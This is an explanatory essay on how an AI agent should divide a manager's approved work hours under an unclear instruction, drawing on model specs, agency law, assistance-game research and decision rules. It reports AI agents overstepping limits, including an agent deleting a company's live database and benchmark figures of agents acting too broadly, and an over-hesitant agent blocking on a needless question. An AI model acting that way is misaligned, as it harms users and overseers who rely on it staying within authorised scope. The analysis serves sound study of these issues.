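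The agent's message to the manager also named the split it would use if she didn't reply. That is acceptable because the agent was already allowed to divide the hours, and the message only told her how it would. If it had written "If I don't hear from you, I'll buy the $3,000 industry report", her silence would not have authorised the purchase, and she might not even have seen the message.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

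Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent and its user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which is the range of decisions the agent may make and side effects it may cause without checking with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money, data and access it may use, and when it must stop for approval. Sometimes a product's design sets the scope, as when a user turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically. For larger jobs, the agent can propose the scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first sends back its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 limit and 24 hours to finish the bookings.

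OpenAI also wanted the scope recorded in a form that software could check, with fields such as tools, time and cost. For the competitor review, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Web search, the company's sales records, up to five copies of the agent |
| Latest time | 8 am tomorrow |
| Maximum cost | 40 hours of agent work |
| Limits on tools | No purchases, and no messages to anyone outside the company |
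| Additional details | The agent may divide the hours among the competitors as it thinks best |

The last entry specifies only who chooses, so a manager who won't rank breadth and depth may still readily agree to it, especially if she would rather not be responsible for the ranking. An agent that expects its manager not to choose could therefore ask for this permission at the start. The entry on tools mentions copies because OpenAI counted starting sub-agents as a high-risk activity that needs explicit authorisation.

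Under the 2025 rules, the agent must keep to the scope even when exceeding it would be in the user's interest. If the agent finds that 60 hours would be enough for five full reviews and more than an hour on each of the other competitors, it may tell the manager and ask for the extra 20 hours, but it may not take them on its own.

The earlier advice on unclear tradeoffs is from the same version. It is about balancing quality against cost and speed, so it doesn't strictly cover breadth and depth, which are both aspects of quality, but it carries over well. The agent has already tried to clarify, so it should look for a split that would be acceptable in either case, and Mixed is the only one in the payoff table. The manager approved the hours, so none of the three splits exposes her to a risk she hasn't approved.

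OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version puts faithfulness to human intent first, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow it.

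Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Three of the changes he describes affect an agent in this position:

- **Side effects.** The section on controlling side effects, which held the advice on unclear tradeoffs in 2025, has moved from "root" level to "user" level. Nobody could override it before, whereas a user can now do so explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he adds that Claude Opus, an AI model, thought it made no practical difference.
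- **Delegation.** A model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not contact competitors therefore can't have one of its copies do it.
- **Predictions.** A model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

The rule on predictions matters most here. The manager's past requests might make the agent fairly sure that she would choose breadth. The agent can use this prediction to divide the hours, because somebody has to divide them. But it should not write "you chose breadth" in the review, or use the prediction to approve something that only she can approve.

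In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith say that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the wait. For example, it might find a way to ask someone a question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It should be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Askell and Carlsmith also list staying within what one was asked and authorised to do among the habits of a good professional, so Claude has no more freedom than OpenAI's models to take another 20 hours without permission.

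Both companies' guidance would let the agent divide the manager's 40 hours after she has answered "both", but the emphasis differs. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an agent should agree on limits beforehand, while the constitution has more guidance for an agent that is already midway through an overnight task and has nobody to ask.

### What courts decided about unclear orders

Courts have long dealt with unclear instructions to human agents. In *Ireland v Livingstone* (1872), a merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar, give or take 50, from agents in Mauritius and set a maximum price. The agents could get only about 400 tons at that price. They shipped it in one vessel, and the merchant refused it. His order could be read as requiring the full amount in a single ship or as allowing the agents to send it in several.

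The House of Lords found for the agents. If an order can reasonably be read in two ways and the agent acts in good faith on one reading, the principal can't disown the result on the grounds that he meant the other.

In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff qualified this protection, saying that the agent must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the instructions, the agent may well have to check with the principal before acting, if there is time, and modern communications make that easier. A letter from Mauritius took weeks in the 1860s, but the manager's agent can reach her in seconds, so it would have a poor defence if it had never asked.

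The agent did ask, so it has done the checking that Goff had in mind. The rest of the doctrine fits less well, because *Ireland v Livingstone* protects an agent who chose one meaning when the principal intended another. The manager's instruction has only one meaning, and she may not have intended any particular split between breadth and depth, so the agent can't claim to have made a reasonable mistake about her intention.

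The closer legal comparison is with an agent who has discretion, such as a broker whose client lets him choose when to sell. That agent must act in good faith, in the client's interests and with reasonable care. This standard is stricter in one way, because an honest reading of the order was enough to protect the sugar agents, while an agent with discretion needs reasons that relate to the principal's benefit. If the manager's agent chose the Wide split because twenty short searches are the easiest to run in parallel, it would be serving its own convenience.

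AI systems are not legal persons, so these cases neither bind nor protect the agent itself. They still offer a useful, long-developed view of what is fair between someone who gives an unclear order and someone who has to carry it out. A principal who leaves a gap can't complain that the agent filled it if the agent checked when it could and filled it sensibly.

### When the agent goes on without an answer

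Companies that make coding agents have had to decide how long an agent should wait for a user's answer before continuing. In July 2026, version 2.1.198 of Anthropic's Claude Code continued without an answer if the user did not reply within 60 seconds. Users objected, and version 2.1.200 made this optional.

There is a good case for some kind of timeout, because a person who starts a long job and goes to lunch doesn't want to come back to find that the agent stopped at its first question. But many people need more than a minute to read a technical question, look something up and reply. A timer also can't distinguish a user who is thinking from one who is away.

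When an agent asks its user for a preference, it already has permission to choose and wants to choose better. If no answer comes after a while, it can reasonably go on, because an answer would improve the work but isn't required. When the agent asks for permission, for example to delete a folder or spend money, it can't go ahead without an answer, however long it has waited. An agent that used a single timer for every question would treat a user's silence about file names the same way as her silence about deleting the files.

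Making the timeout optional partly solves this. A user who switches it on has agreed in advance that the agent may proceed when she doesn't answer, which is much better evidence of permission than an unexplained silence. But she may not have been thinking of deletions when she changed the setting, so an agent should still wait for permission before doing anything destructive.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has also used timed questions, and it later gained questions that let it carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. How well that works depends on the order of the tasks. In the competitor review, the agent could begin with the industry reports that cover several competitors at once, since it would need them under any split. If those take ten hours of work and five copies of the agent share it, the manager has two hours to reply before the agent has to commit to breadth or depth.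 Starting with a full review of one competitor would reduce the manager's options while the agent waited for her reply.

Agents can also stop to ask unnecessary questions. Willison (2026) quotes Theo Browne, who tried OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and asked it to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, the model was "blocked", waiting for him to say which of two video files one of its own subagents wrote to, which he had no way of knowing. This is a single complaint about a pre-release model, but the question clearly needed neither the user's preference nor his permission. The agent could have looked up the answer or picked either file name.

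### How often agents exceed their authority

Browne's agent was too hesitant, but in experiments agents more often go too far. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case. An agent at a company called PocketOS was reportedly working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Its instructions had not confined it to the test environment.

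To measure this kind of behaviour, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks for software systems, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of changes to a program's code). Each task has one correct, safe action. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, 2,208 in all, and changed three things:

- how clearly the instruction states the action
- how exactly it identifies the object, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one"
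- whether a mistake would be contained or would spread to shared or live systems

The agents ran with no human confirmation. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. A run was safe if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed.

| Agent and model | Safe | Overstepped | Asked a question | Overstepped, as a share of runs where it acted |
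|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% | 68% |

The remaining runs ended in other ways, such as a plan or a refusal. The figures in the last column, 55.8% to 67.8%, cover only runs in which the agent acted, though the paper's abstract presents them as covering all runs. Across all runs, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3%, which is still a lot for agents with access to live systems.

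The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would be contained and 64.0% where it would spread. A careful person would hesitate much more in the second case. An agent's willingness to act is therefore poor evidence that acting is safe.

Vague references to the object did the most harm. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Agents usually picked something plausible from what they could see and went ahead. Even when the object was named exactly, agents did something too broad in 31.4% of the runs where they acted.

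Agents asked more often as the object of a request became vaguer, but asking did not rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Claude Code asked in 30% of runs when the action was stated most clearly, 34% and 63% at the next two levels, and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives an agent something definite to ask about, such as which of three branches the user means, while a vague purpose doesn't. A choice between breadth and depth is closer to a vague purpose, so an agent may be more likely to guess than to ask unless it first turns the choice into two concrete deliverables.

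These results don't transfer directly to the manager's review, because each task had a single correct action, while several ways of dividing her hours would be defensible. Most of the models were also small, and current models may be more careful. The more relevant finding for her is that agents went beyond what the task needed more often when it involved running systems. They did so in 60% and 77% of runs on the two groups of such tasks, compared with 14% to 38% on tasks that changed one contained thing, such as a file or a build output. Writing a document is like the contained tasks, but sending it to people, or changing the company's prices because of it, is more like working on a running system.

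The software around a model also affects whether it asks the user. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside Codex and 11% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model a specific tool for asking. They recommend providing such a tool and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. But they also cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that users don't read every request carefully.

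They therefore also recommend limits that don't rely on the agent's cooperation, such as having the operating system block destructive commands. Similarly, an agent without a payment card or an outside email account can't overspend or write to a competitor, however badly it judges what the manager would have wanted.

### A test, and three versions of the review

Before settling a choice alone, an agent can ask itself four questions. The choice of questions is a judgement based on the rules, cases and experiments above, and no company or court has adopted them in this form.

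1. **Reversibility.** If the choice is wrong, can the principal put it right afterwards without much loss?
2. **Cost.** Does it stay within the time and money that she approved?
3. **Third parties.** Does it leave alone everyone who hasn't agreed to be involved?
4. **Distance from the request.** Did she ask for this kind of action, or does the agent merely think it would help?

If all four answers are yes, the agent may choose, even if the principal has only said "both" or has not replied. If the problem is the cost, the effect on other people or the distance from the request, the agent needs explicit permission. Reversibility requires more judgement. The agent can't recover an hour spent on the wrong competitor, but the manager had already agreed to spend that hour on something. The agent should stop if the loss would be larger than the one she has already accepted.

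The table applies the questions to three versions of the competitor review. The first is the original. In the second, the manager has told the agent to email the finished review at 8 am to her board, which will use it to decide which products to drop. She will be on a flight at that time. In the third, the agent could learn more by buying every competitor's product, at about $400 each, and questioning the competitors' sales staff.

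| Question | Review for the manager only | Review sent to the board | Purchases and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she put it right? | Yes, the agent can do more work tomorrow | Hardly, once the board has decided | No, for the calls; perhaps, for the purchases |
| Is the cost approved? | Yes, 40 hours | Yes, 40 hours | No, about $8,000 extra |
| Does it leave others alone? | Yes | No, the board relies on it | No, sales staff give up their time |
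| Did she ask for it? | Yes | Yes, including the email | No |
| May the agent choose alone? | Yes, any split it can justify | Yes, but only a cautious split | No |

In the first version, the agent can go ahead. If it chooses the wrong five competitors, the manager loses a few hours, perhaps a day.

The second version is harder. A wrong split could lead the board to drop the wrong product, and the manager won't be there to explain what the review left out. But she told the agent to send the review, knowing it couldn't be complete. If the agent held it back, the board would have to decide without it, and that would be just as hard to undo. The agent should tell her before her flight which split it plans to use. If she doesn't reply, it should choose the Mixed split, so that the board has something on every competitor, and explain on the first page how much time each one got. It shouldn't choose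 the Narrow split without her agreement, because the board might assume the fifteen missing competitors were unimportant.

In the third version, the agent should ask her whether it may spend $8,000 and contact the sales staff, and continue with public sources until she answers. It would also need her permission to buy a single product for $400, because she approved hours of work but no spending. If she had replied "you decide" when the agent asked how to divide its time, that would not authorize the purchases either.

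## What assistance games say about acting on unknown priorities

An agent with permission to divide the manager's 40 hours must still act without knowing the manager's priorities. Researchers study this problem with formal models called assistance games, in which an agent tries to serve a person's goals without being told what they are. The theory supports some of the agent's choices so far, such as starting with work that every split needs. But the standard version assumes that the person has a settled goal, and a manager who answers "both" may not have one.

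### The parts of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for two players, a human and a robot. The competitor review has all the parts of this game.

| Part of the game | In the competitor review |
|---|---|
| States | The hours spent on each competitor so far, and the hours left |
| The human's actions | The manager's instructions and replies |
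| The robot's actions | Spending an hour on a competitor, or asking a question |
| A rule for how actions change the state | An hour of research improves one profile and leaves one hour fewer |
| A shared reward that depends on a parameter, θ | How well the review serves her, where θ is what she wants from it |
| Starting probabilities for the state and θ | What the agent believes about her before she replies |
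| A discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | Of little importance in a single night |

At the start, only the human observes θ. In each round, the human and the robot both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and she benefits from teaching the robot.

Finding the best strategies for two players with different information is usually very hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. The robot can play as well as possible without finding out what θ is, using only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each value of θ. Once no more information will arrive, it should do what is best for the average θ under that belief. In the payoff table, this means picking the split with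 the highest average score, which at even odds is Mixed.

### Doing the work that every goal needs

An agent in this game can work and learn at the same time. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and hasn't said which filling she wants. The robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when it has to choose one. In the competitor review, the agent can start with the industry reports that cover several competitors, since it needs them whether the principal prefers breadth or depth.

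Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse a version in which the agent learns the whole goal at some later time that it can't influence. They compare it to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where he can quickly reach many likely customers. In this "delayed specification" game, they prove, the value of a plan has two parts: the average reward before the agent learns the goal, and its ability afterwards to achieve whichever goal it turns out to be. If the agent has the same chance p of learning the goal at every step, it should score each state it could move to by

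(1 − p) × average reward there + p × average of the best result it could still reach from there under each goal

The second term is the agent's reason to keep its options open. Suppose the manager may rank her aims after the agent has done some of the work. The table shows the best score the agent can still reach after each of three ways of starting.

| What the agent does first | If she then says "breadth" | If she then says "depth" | Average |
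|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the industry reports that every split needs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Spends four hours on each of five competitors | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Spends one hour on each of the twenty | 90 | 65 | 77.5 |

The agent can still complete the Mixed split from any of these starts, so all three average 67.5 if she never answers. Reading the shared reports first is therefore never worse than the other two starts, and it is better whenever she might reply. Starting with five competitors looks slightly better than starting with all twenty, but only if the agent already knows which five matter. Spending an hour on each of the twenty would help it find out, and that could easily be worth more than the 2.5-point difference between the two starts.

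An agent gains nothing by keeping its options open if its principal never states her priorities. Turner and colleagues show that as the expected wait for her answer grows without limit, the agent can do no better than aim for the highest average reward. A manager who has already said "both" may well never rank her aims, so the agent shouldn't leave hours unused in the hope that she will.

Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximises its own ability to achieve future goals may do harm, because it could prevent people from correcting it. In the review, for instance, the agent could ask for access to more of the company's systems than it needs, to keep its options open. *AvE* (2020) proposes instead that an assistant increase the person's control over her surroundings, without inferring her goal. The agent could do something similar by organising its sources and drafts so that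 the manager can extend any profile herself.

### What the reply "both" reveals

In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. While a robot watches, she makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she makes one of each, the robot learns what she wants from that choice.

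Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, which loses her 0.02 on her own work and gains her 4.1 from the robot's. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), and the robot infers that her preference is nearly even.

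"Both" may likewise mean that the manager wants a balance. But she loses nothing by saying it and may have other reasons to, so the agent has to consider how likely she would be to say it under each aim. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.4 that she wants breadth, 0.4 that she wants depth and 0.2 that she wants a balance.

| What she wants | Belief before | Chance that she would say "both" | Product | Belief after |
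|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Depth | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Balance | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

If a split's score for a manager who wants balance is the average of its scores for breadth and depth, Mixed is the agent's best choice both before and after her reply. The reply does make a second question less useful. A sure answer adds nothing if she wants balance, because the agent is already choosing Mixed, and adds 22.5 points on average if she wants breadth or depth. The chance that she wants breadth or depth is 0.8 before the reply and 0.47 after it, so a sure answer is worth 22.5 × 0.8 = 18 points before and 22.5 × 0.47 = 10.6 points after. If interrupting her loses 5 points, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a usable answer is at least 0.28 before the reply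 and 0.47 after it.

These results depend on the invented chances in the third column. If the manager would say "both" whatever she wanted, perhaps because she doesn't believe the estimate of eight hours per review, the three chances are equal and the agent learns nothing from her reply. Its belief stays at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a sure answer is still worth 18 points. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be this kind of manager or the kind in the table, the chance of a balance rises only to 0.28 and a sure answer is worth 16.1 points.

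*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a related objection, that the whole approach replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying starting probabilities for every possible reward. An agent that has worked for this manager for a year could estimate those probabilities from her past reviews, but a new agent would mostly be guessing.

The agent can learn more from the reply "both" if it tells its principal in advance what it will do with that reply. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows why this matters, using an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, shape A requires the person to put a block at the side, while shape B lets her put it at the side or on top.

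If the robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, seeing a block at the side raises its belief in shape A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was below a third, the result is still below a half, and the robot builds shape B whatever she does. If the robot instead assumes that she chooses her moves to inform it, it concludes that a block at the side means shape A, because she would have put the block on top to make clear that she wanted shape B. For a class of games in which the person has a distinct action for each goal, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one move is enough to reveal the goal.

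Suppose the agent had written, "If you answer 'both', I'll look briefly at all twenty and then study five more closely." A manager who mainly wanted breadth would have had a reason to say "breadth". If the chance of her answering "both" were 0.05 when she wanted breadth, 0.05 when she wanted depth and 0.95 when she wanted a balance, that answer would raise the chance that she wanted a balance to 0.83. Even a fully reliable answer to a further question would then add only 3.9 points, less than the agent would lose by interrupting her. But this inference works only if she reads the message carefully and knows what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have criticised this kind of inference because it can fail when people aren't trying to teach the robot.

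### When she is still learning what she wants

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that an assistance game assumes the person knows something about her goal. This is the assumption most likely to be false for the manager.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped it. In their version, a person repeatedly faces several options and doesn't know how good each one is for her. Each round has three steps:

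1. She suggests an option, based on her experience so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. She finds out how much she likes the result, but the robot does not.

If the human already knows which option is best and only occasionally suggests a worse one, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often. The expected total loss from its mistakes then stays below a fixed limit, however long they continue. If she is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose she tries a good option once, has bad luck with it and goes back to a mediocre one. The robot takes her repeated suggestions as a preference and keeps choosing the mediocre option, so she never gets the experience that would change her mind.

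Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose among four options in each of 50 rounds. Each choice succeeded or failed, and the table shows how many successes the robot's help added or removed on average.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows what is best |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with an occasional random choice | +2.13 | −3.95 |
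| Same option after a success, a different one after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that could still turn out to be good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly ideal strategy for learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, helping a learner as if her preferences were settled was worse than not helping her. The small loss in the last row, when the robot did know how she learned, came from imperfect training. The person who switches after a failure gained the most from help, although her strategy is poor when she is alone. The robot can always tell from her next suggestion whether she liked the last result, so it can work out everything she has learned. More generally, the assisted pair did better when the simulated person's first few choices revealed more about the best option.

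When Chan and colleagues made the robot choose between acting and letting the person act, it first tried all the options so that she could experience them, then watched what she chose, and finally used what it had seen. The agent could do the same over a series of reviews. A manager who has asked for twenty short profiles three times may have done so only because she has never seen a full review. The agent could send her a different split each quarter and note what she asks for next before settling on one. On a single night, it can do little more than offer the short and long versions of one profile described earlier.

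These were simple simulated strategies, and real managers learn in messier ways. The simulated person also had a best option to discover. If the manager forms her preferences as she goes, there may be no fixed best option for her or the agent to learn.

### When she cannot rank the splits

Some people can't rank two options even after seeing both. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add such preferences to assistance games. In their version, the human tells the robot her preferences between possible actions, and the robot uses them to learn what she values. It can then act, leave the decision to her, or do nothing.

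They first consider a person who can rank everything. They prove that the robot will always accept her supervision if she is fully rational. If she is not, it will do so only if it tracks its uncertainty about what she values, and even that may not be enough.

Benavoli and colleagues then prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot. She may pick at random, and so choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday. The robot assumes that one option is better for her or that the two are equal, so it treats the reversal as a mistake. They conclude that the robot needs a model in which "I can't compare these" is a possible preference.

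This is a problem for the question "Could you reply A or B by 7 pm?" recommended earlier. If the manager can't compare the two deliverables and picks one at random, the agent will infer a preference she doesn't have. Offering a third reply, "I can't choose", would reduce that risk, but it would also give her an easy way to avoid thinking. The earlier wording partly solves the problem, because she can get the Mixed split by not replying.

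The result is limited to people who are forced to choose, whereas the manager refused to. The game also assumes that she has private values for the robot to learn, even if they don't rank every option. A common way to represent such values is to give her several scoring functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if it scores at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. If we use the two columns of the payoff table as her scoring functions, none of the three splits meets this condition against another, so she has no preference among them and the agent needs another rule to choose.

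### When several principals disagree

The manager may also ask for both because she wants breadth and her sales director wants depth. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different goals. The robot combines their rewards into a single score, for example by adding them up or by using only the reward of the person who does worst.

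Suppose the breadth column of the payoff table gives the manager's scores and the depth column gives the director's. Mixed has the highest total, 135, compared with 120 for Wide and 110 for Narrow. It also gives the worse-off person 65, compared with 30 for Wide and 20 for Narrow. Mixed is therefore the best choice whether the agent maximises the total or the worse-off person's score, provided that the manager and director are honest.

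But the director can do better by exaggerating. If he says that Wide is worth 0 to him and Mixed only 20, the totals become 90 for Wide, 90 for Mixed and 110 for Narrow. The agent then chooses Narrow, which raises the director's true score from 65 to 90 and lowers the manager's from 70 to 20. When the game has several principals, each may have a reason to mislead the agent, which a single principal does not.

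Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how hard it is to prevent people from misleading a robot about what they want. The theorem applies when people care little about what they give up while showing the robot their preferences, compared with what the robot does afterwards. In that case, a method that doesn't involve chance must either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide if everyone is to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In another version of the game, people have to live with the choices they use to show their preferences, so they lose something by misleading the robot and have less reason to do it.

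An agent can usually take the simpler step of asking who has the authority to decide. If only the manager does, the director can't outvote her. If they are joint principals, the agent could offer them only two deliverables and agree with them beforehand on how to settle a tie. It should also not take "depth is essential" at face value from someone who knows his colleague has asked for breadth.

### What reaches present agents

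Most assistance-game research uses small, artificial tasks because planning under uncertainty about a person's goal quickly becomes intractable, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero*. They trained an assistant for building tasks in the video game *Minecraft*, a much larger problem than choosing between paperclips and staples but still very different from writing a market review.

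*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee for learning to assist over many rounds. In each round, the human knows her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both then see the reward. Her preference may change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions.

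The methods guarantee the pair about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Without prior coordination, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round is about three times smaller over 10,000 rounds than over 100. If the two agree beforehand on what sequences of her actions will mean, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, and the shortfall per round is about ten times smaller over 10,000 rounds than over 100. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and many ordinary ones may go much better.

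The guarantee doesn't cover the competitor review, because it requires many rounds, a score that the agent sees after each one, and a manager who follows her half of the method. An agent that writes weekly briefings and gets a rating for each comes closer to meeting these conditions, but the manager's preferences may change in response to what it sends her, which the guarantee excludes. The advantage of agreeing on a code suggests that a manager and an agent who work together often could settle once what "both" means, for instance a short look at everything followed by more time on five items.

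Developers don't usually train language models by solving assistance games. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method discourages clarifying questions. Benavoli and colleagues add that the people comparing answers usually have to pick one, even if they can't rank them. A model trained this way may learn to act as if everyone can give a definite ranking.

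Some methods from earlier sections are closer to an assistance game. CIGAsk and the method of Deng and colleagues train a model to uncover a hidden goal, and the method of Dong and colleagues weighs asking against acting without special training. An agent could do this for three splits and three possible aims in a few lines. Its probabilities would still be guesses, so it should check whether its choice changes when they do. If Mixed is best under every plausible set of probabilities, the agent has good reason to use it. If a small change makes Wide or Narrow best, the agent needs a rule that doesn't rely on them.

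## Choosing a default split

It is past seven, the manager hasn't replied, and the agent may divide the 40 hours as it thinks best. It now needs a default split to use when it has no usable answer. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. The main ones give the same split on the current payoff table if the odds are roughly even, but they can give different splits when the compromise is poor.

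### Expected score, regret and the worst case

| Split | Score if breadth matters | Score if depth matters | Average at even odds | Maximum regret | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Narrow | 20 | 90 | 55 | 70 | 20 |
| Mixed | 70 | 65 | 67.5 | 25 | 65 |

Under the expected-score rule, the agent picks the split with the highest average score, weighted by how likely each aim is. If q is the probability that breadth matters, which the agent estimates as in an assistance game, Wide averages 30 + 60q, Narrow 90 − 70q and Mixed 65 + 5q. Wide is best when q is above 0.64, Narrow when it is below 0.33, and Mixed in between. The agent therefore only needs to know roughly which range q is in.

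An agent without even that can use regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines it for a system that decides on behalf of a user whose preferences it doesn't know:

regret = best score that any option gets under an aim − score of the chosen option under that aim

Under the minimax regret rule, the agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Wide has a regret of 0 if breadth matters and 60 points if depth does. Narrow's regret can reach 70 points. Mixed's is either 20 or 25, so the agent picks Mixed.

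The best-worst-case rule looks only at each split's lowest score. It also picks Mixed, whose lowest score is 65.

Choosing by regret or by the worst case leaves out probability. If the manager's last ten requests were all for price lists and q is 0.95, Wide averages 87 and Mixed about 70, but both rules still lead to Mixed. An agent with evidence that good should use it to choose the split.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates another flaw in the worst-case rule with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away loses 1 unit whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. The worst-case rule requires throwing the ladder away, no matter how strongly tests suggest that it is sound.

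Something similar can happen with the review. Suppose the manager might lose interest in the whole subject overnight, and Wide would then score 12 and the other two splits 10. The worst-case rule now picks Wide because of a 2-point difference in a case where the agent's choice hardly matters. Minimax regret still picks Mixed. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that regret counts against a plan only where another plan would have done better.

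### How far to trust a small maximum regret

Savage had introduced the regret rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In the later book he called the quantity "loss", because he thought "regret" too emotional. He treated the rule as a rule of thumb at best, which he thought tended to be acceptable when the maximum regret was small compared with what other serious options could lose. Mixed meets that condition here, with a maximum regret of 25 points against 60 and 70 for the other two splits. If someone argues for another split, the agent can answer that the manager loses at most 25 points with Mixed and could lose more with Wide or Narrow.

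The rule becomes more useful when the agent knows a little about what the manager wants. Regan and Boutilier apply it to cases where a system knows only a range for each of the user's values. Suppose the agent takes "both" to mean that breadth counts for 30% to 70% of what the manager wants, and scores each split by the weighted average of its two columns. The maximum regret of Mixed then falls from 25 to 3.5, compared with 21 for Wide and 31 for Narrow. The agent can therefore choose Mixed and lose little, wherever in that range her preference falls.

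Their experiments support this. On 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown values, a system that used regret to choose both its plans and its yes-or-no questions found the best plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, having removed only about a third of its original uncertainty. No manager would answer 100 questions, and the users were simulated, but the result suggests that an agent can serve someone well while knowing little about her.

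An agent that uses one default for many principals has another reason to minimize its maximum regret. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always heads for that corner scores almost perfectly on average but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that training for the highest average reward can produce such a mouse if the exceptions are rare enough, and that training for the smallest maximum regret can't. In practice, the regret-based training in their experiments was more robust but still failed sometimes. An agent that always chose Wide because most of its principals want breadth would similarly do well on average but fail the occasional principal who needed depth.

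### When the compromise serves nobody

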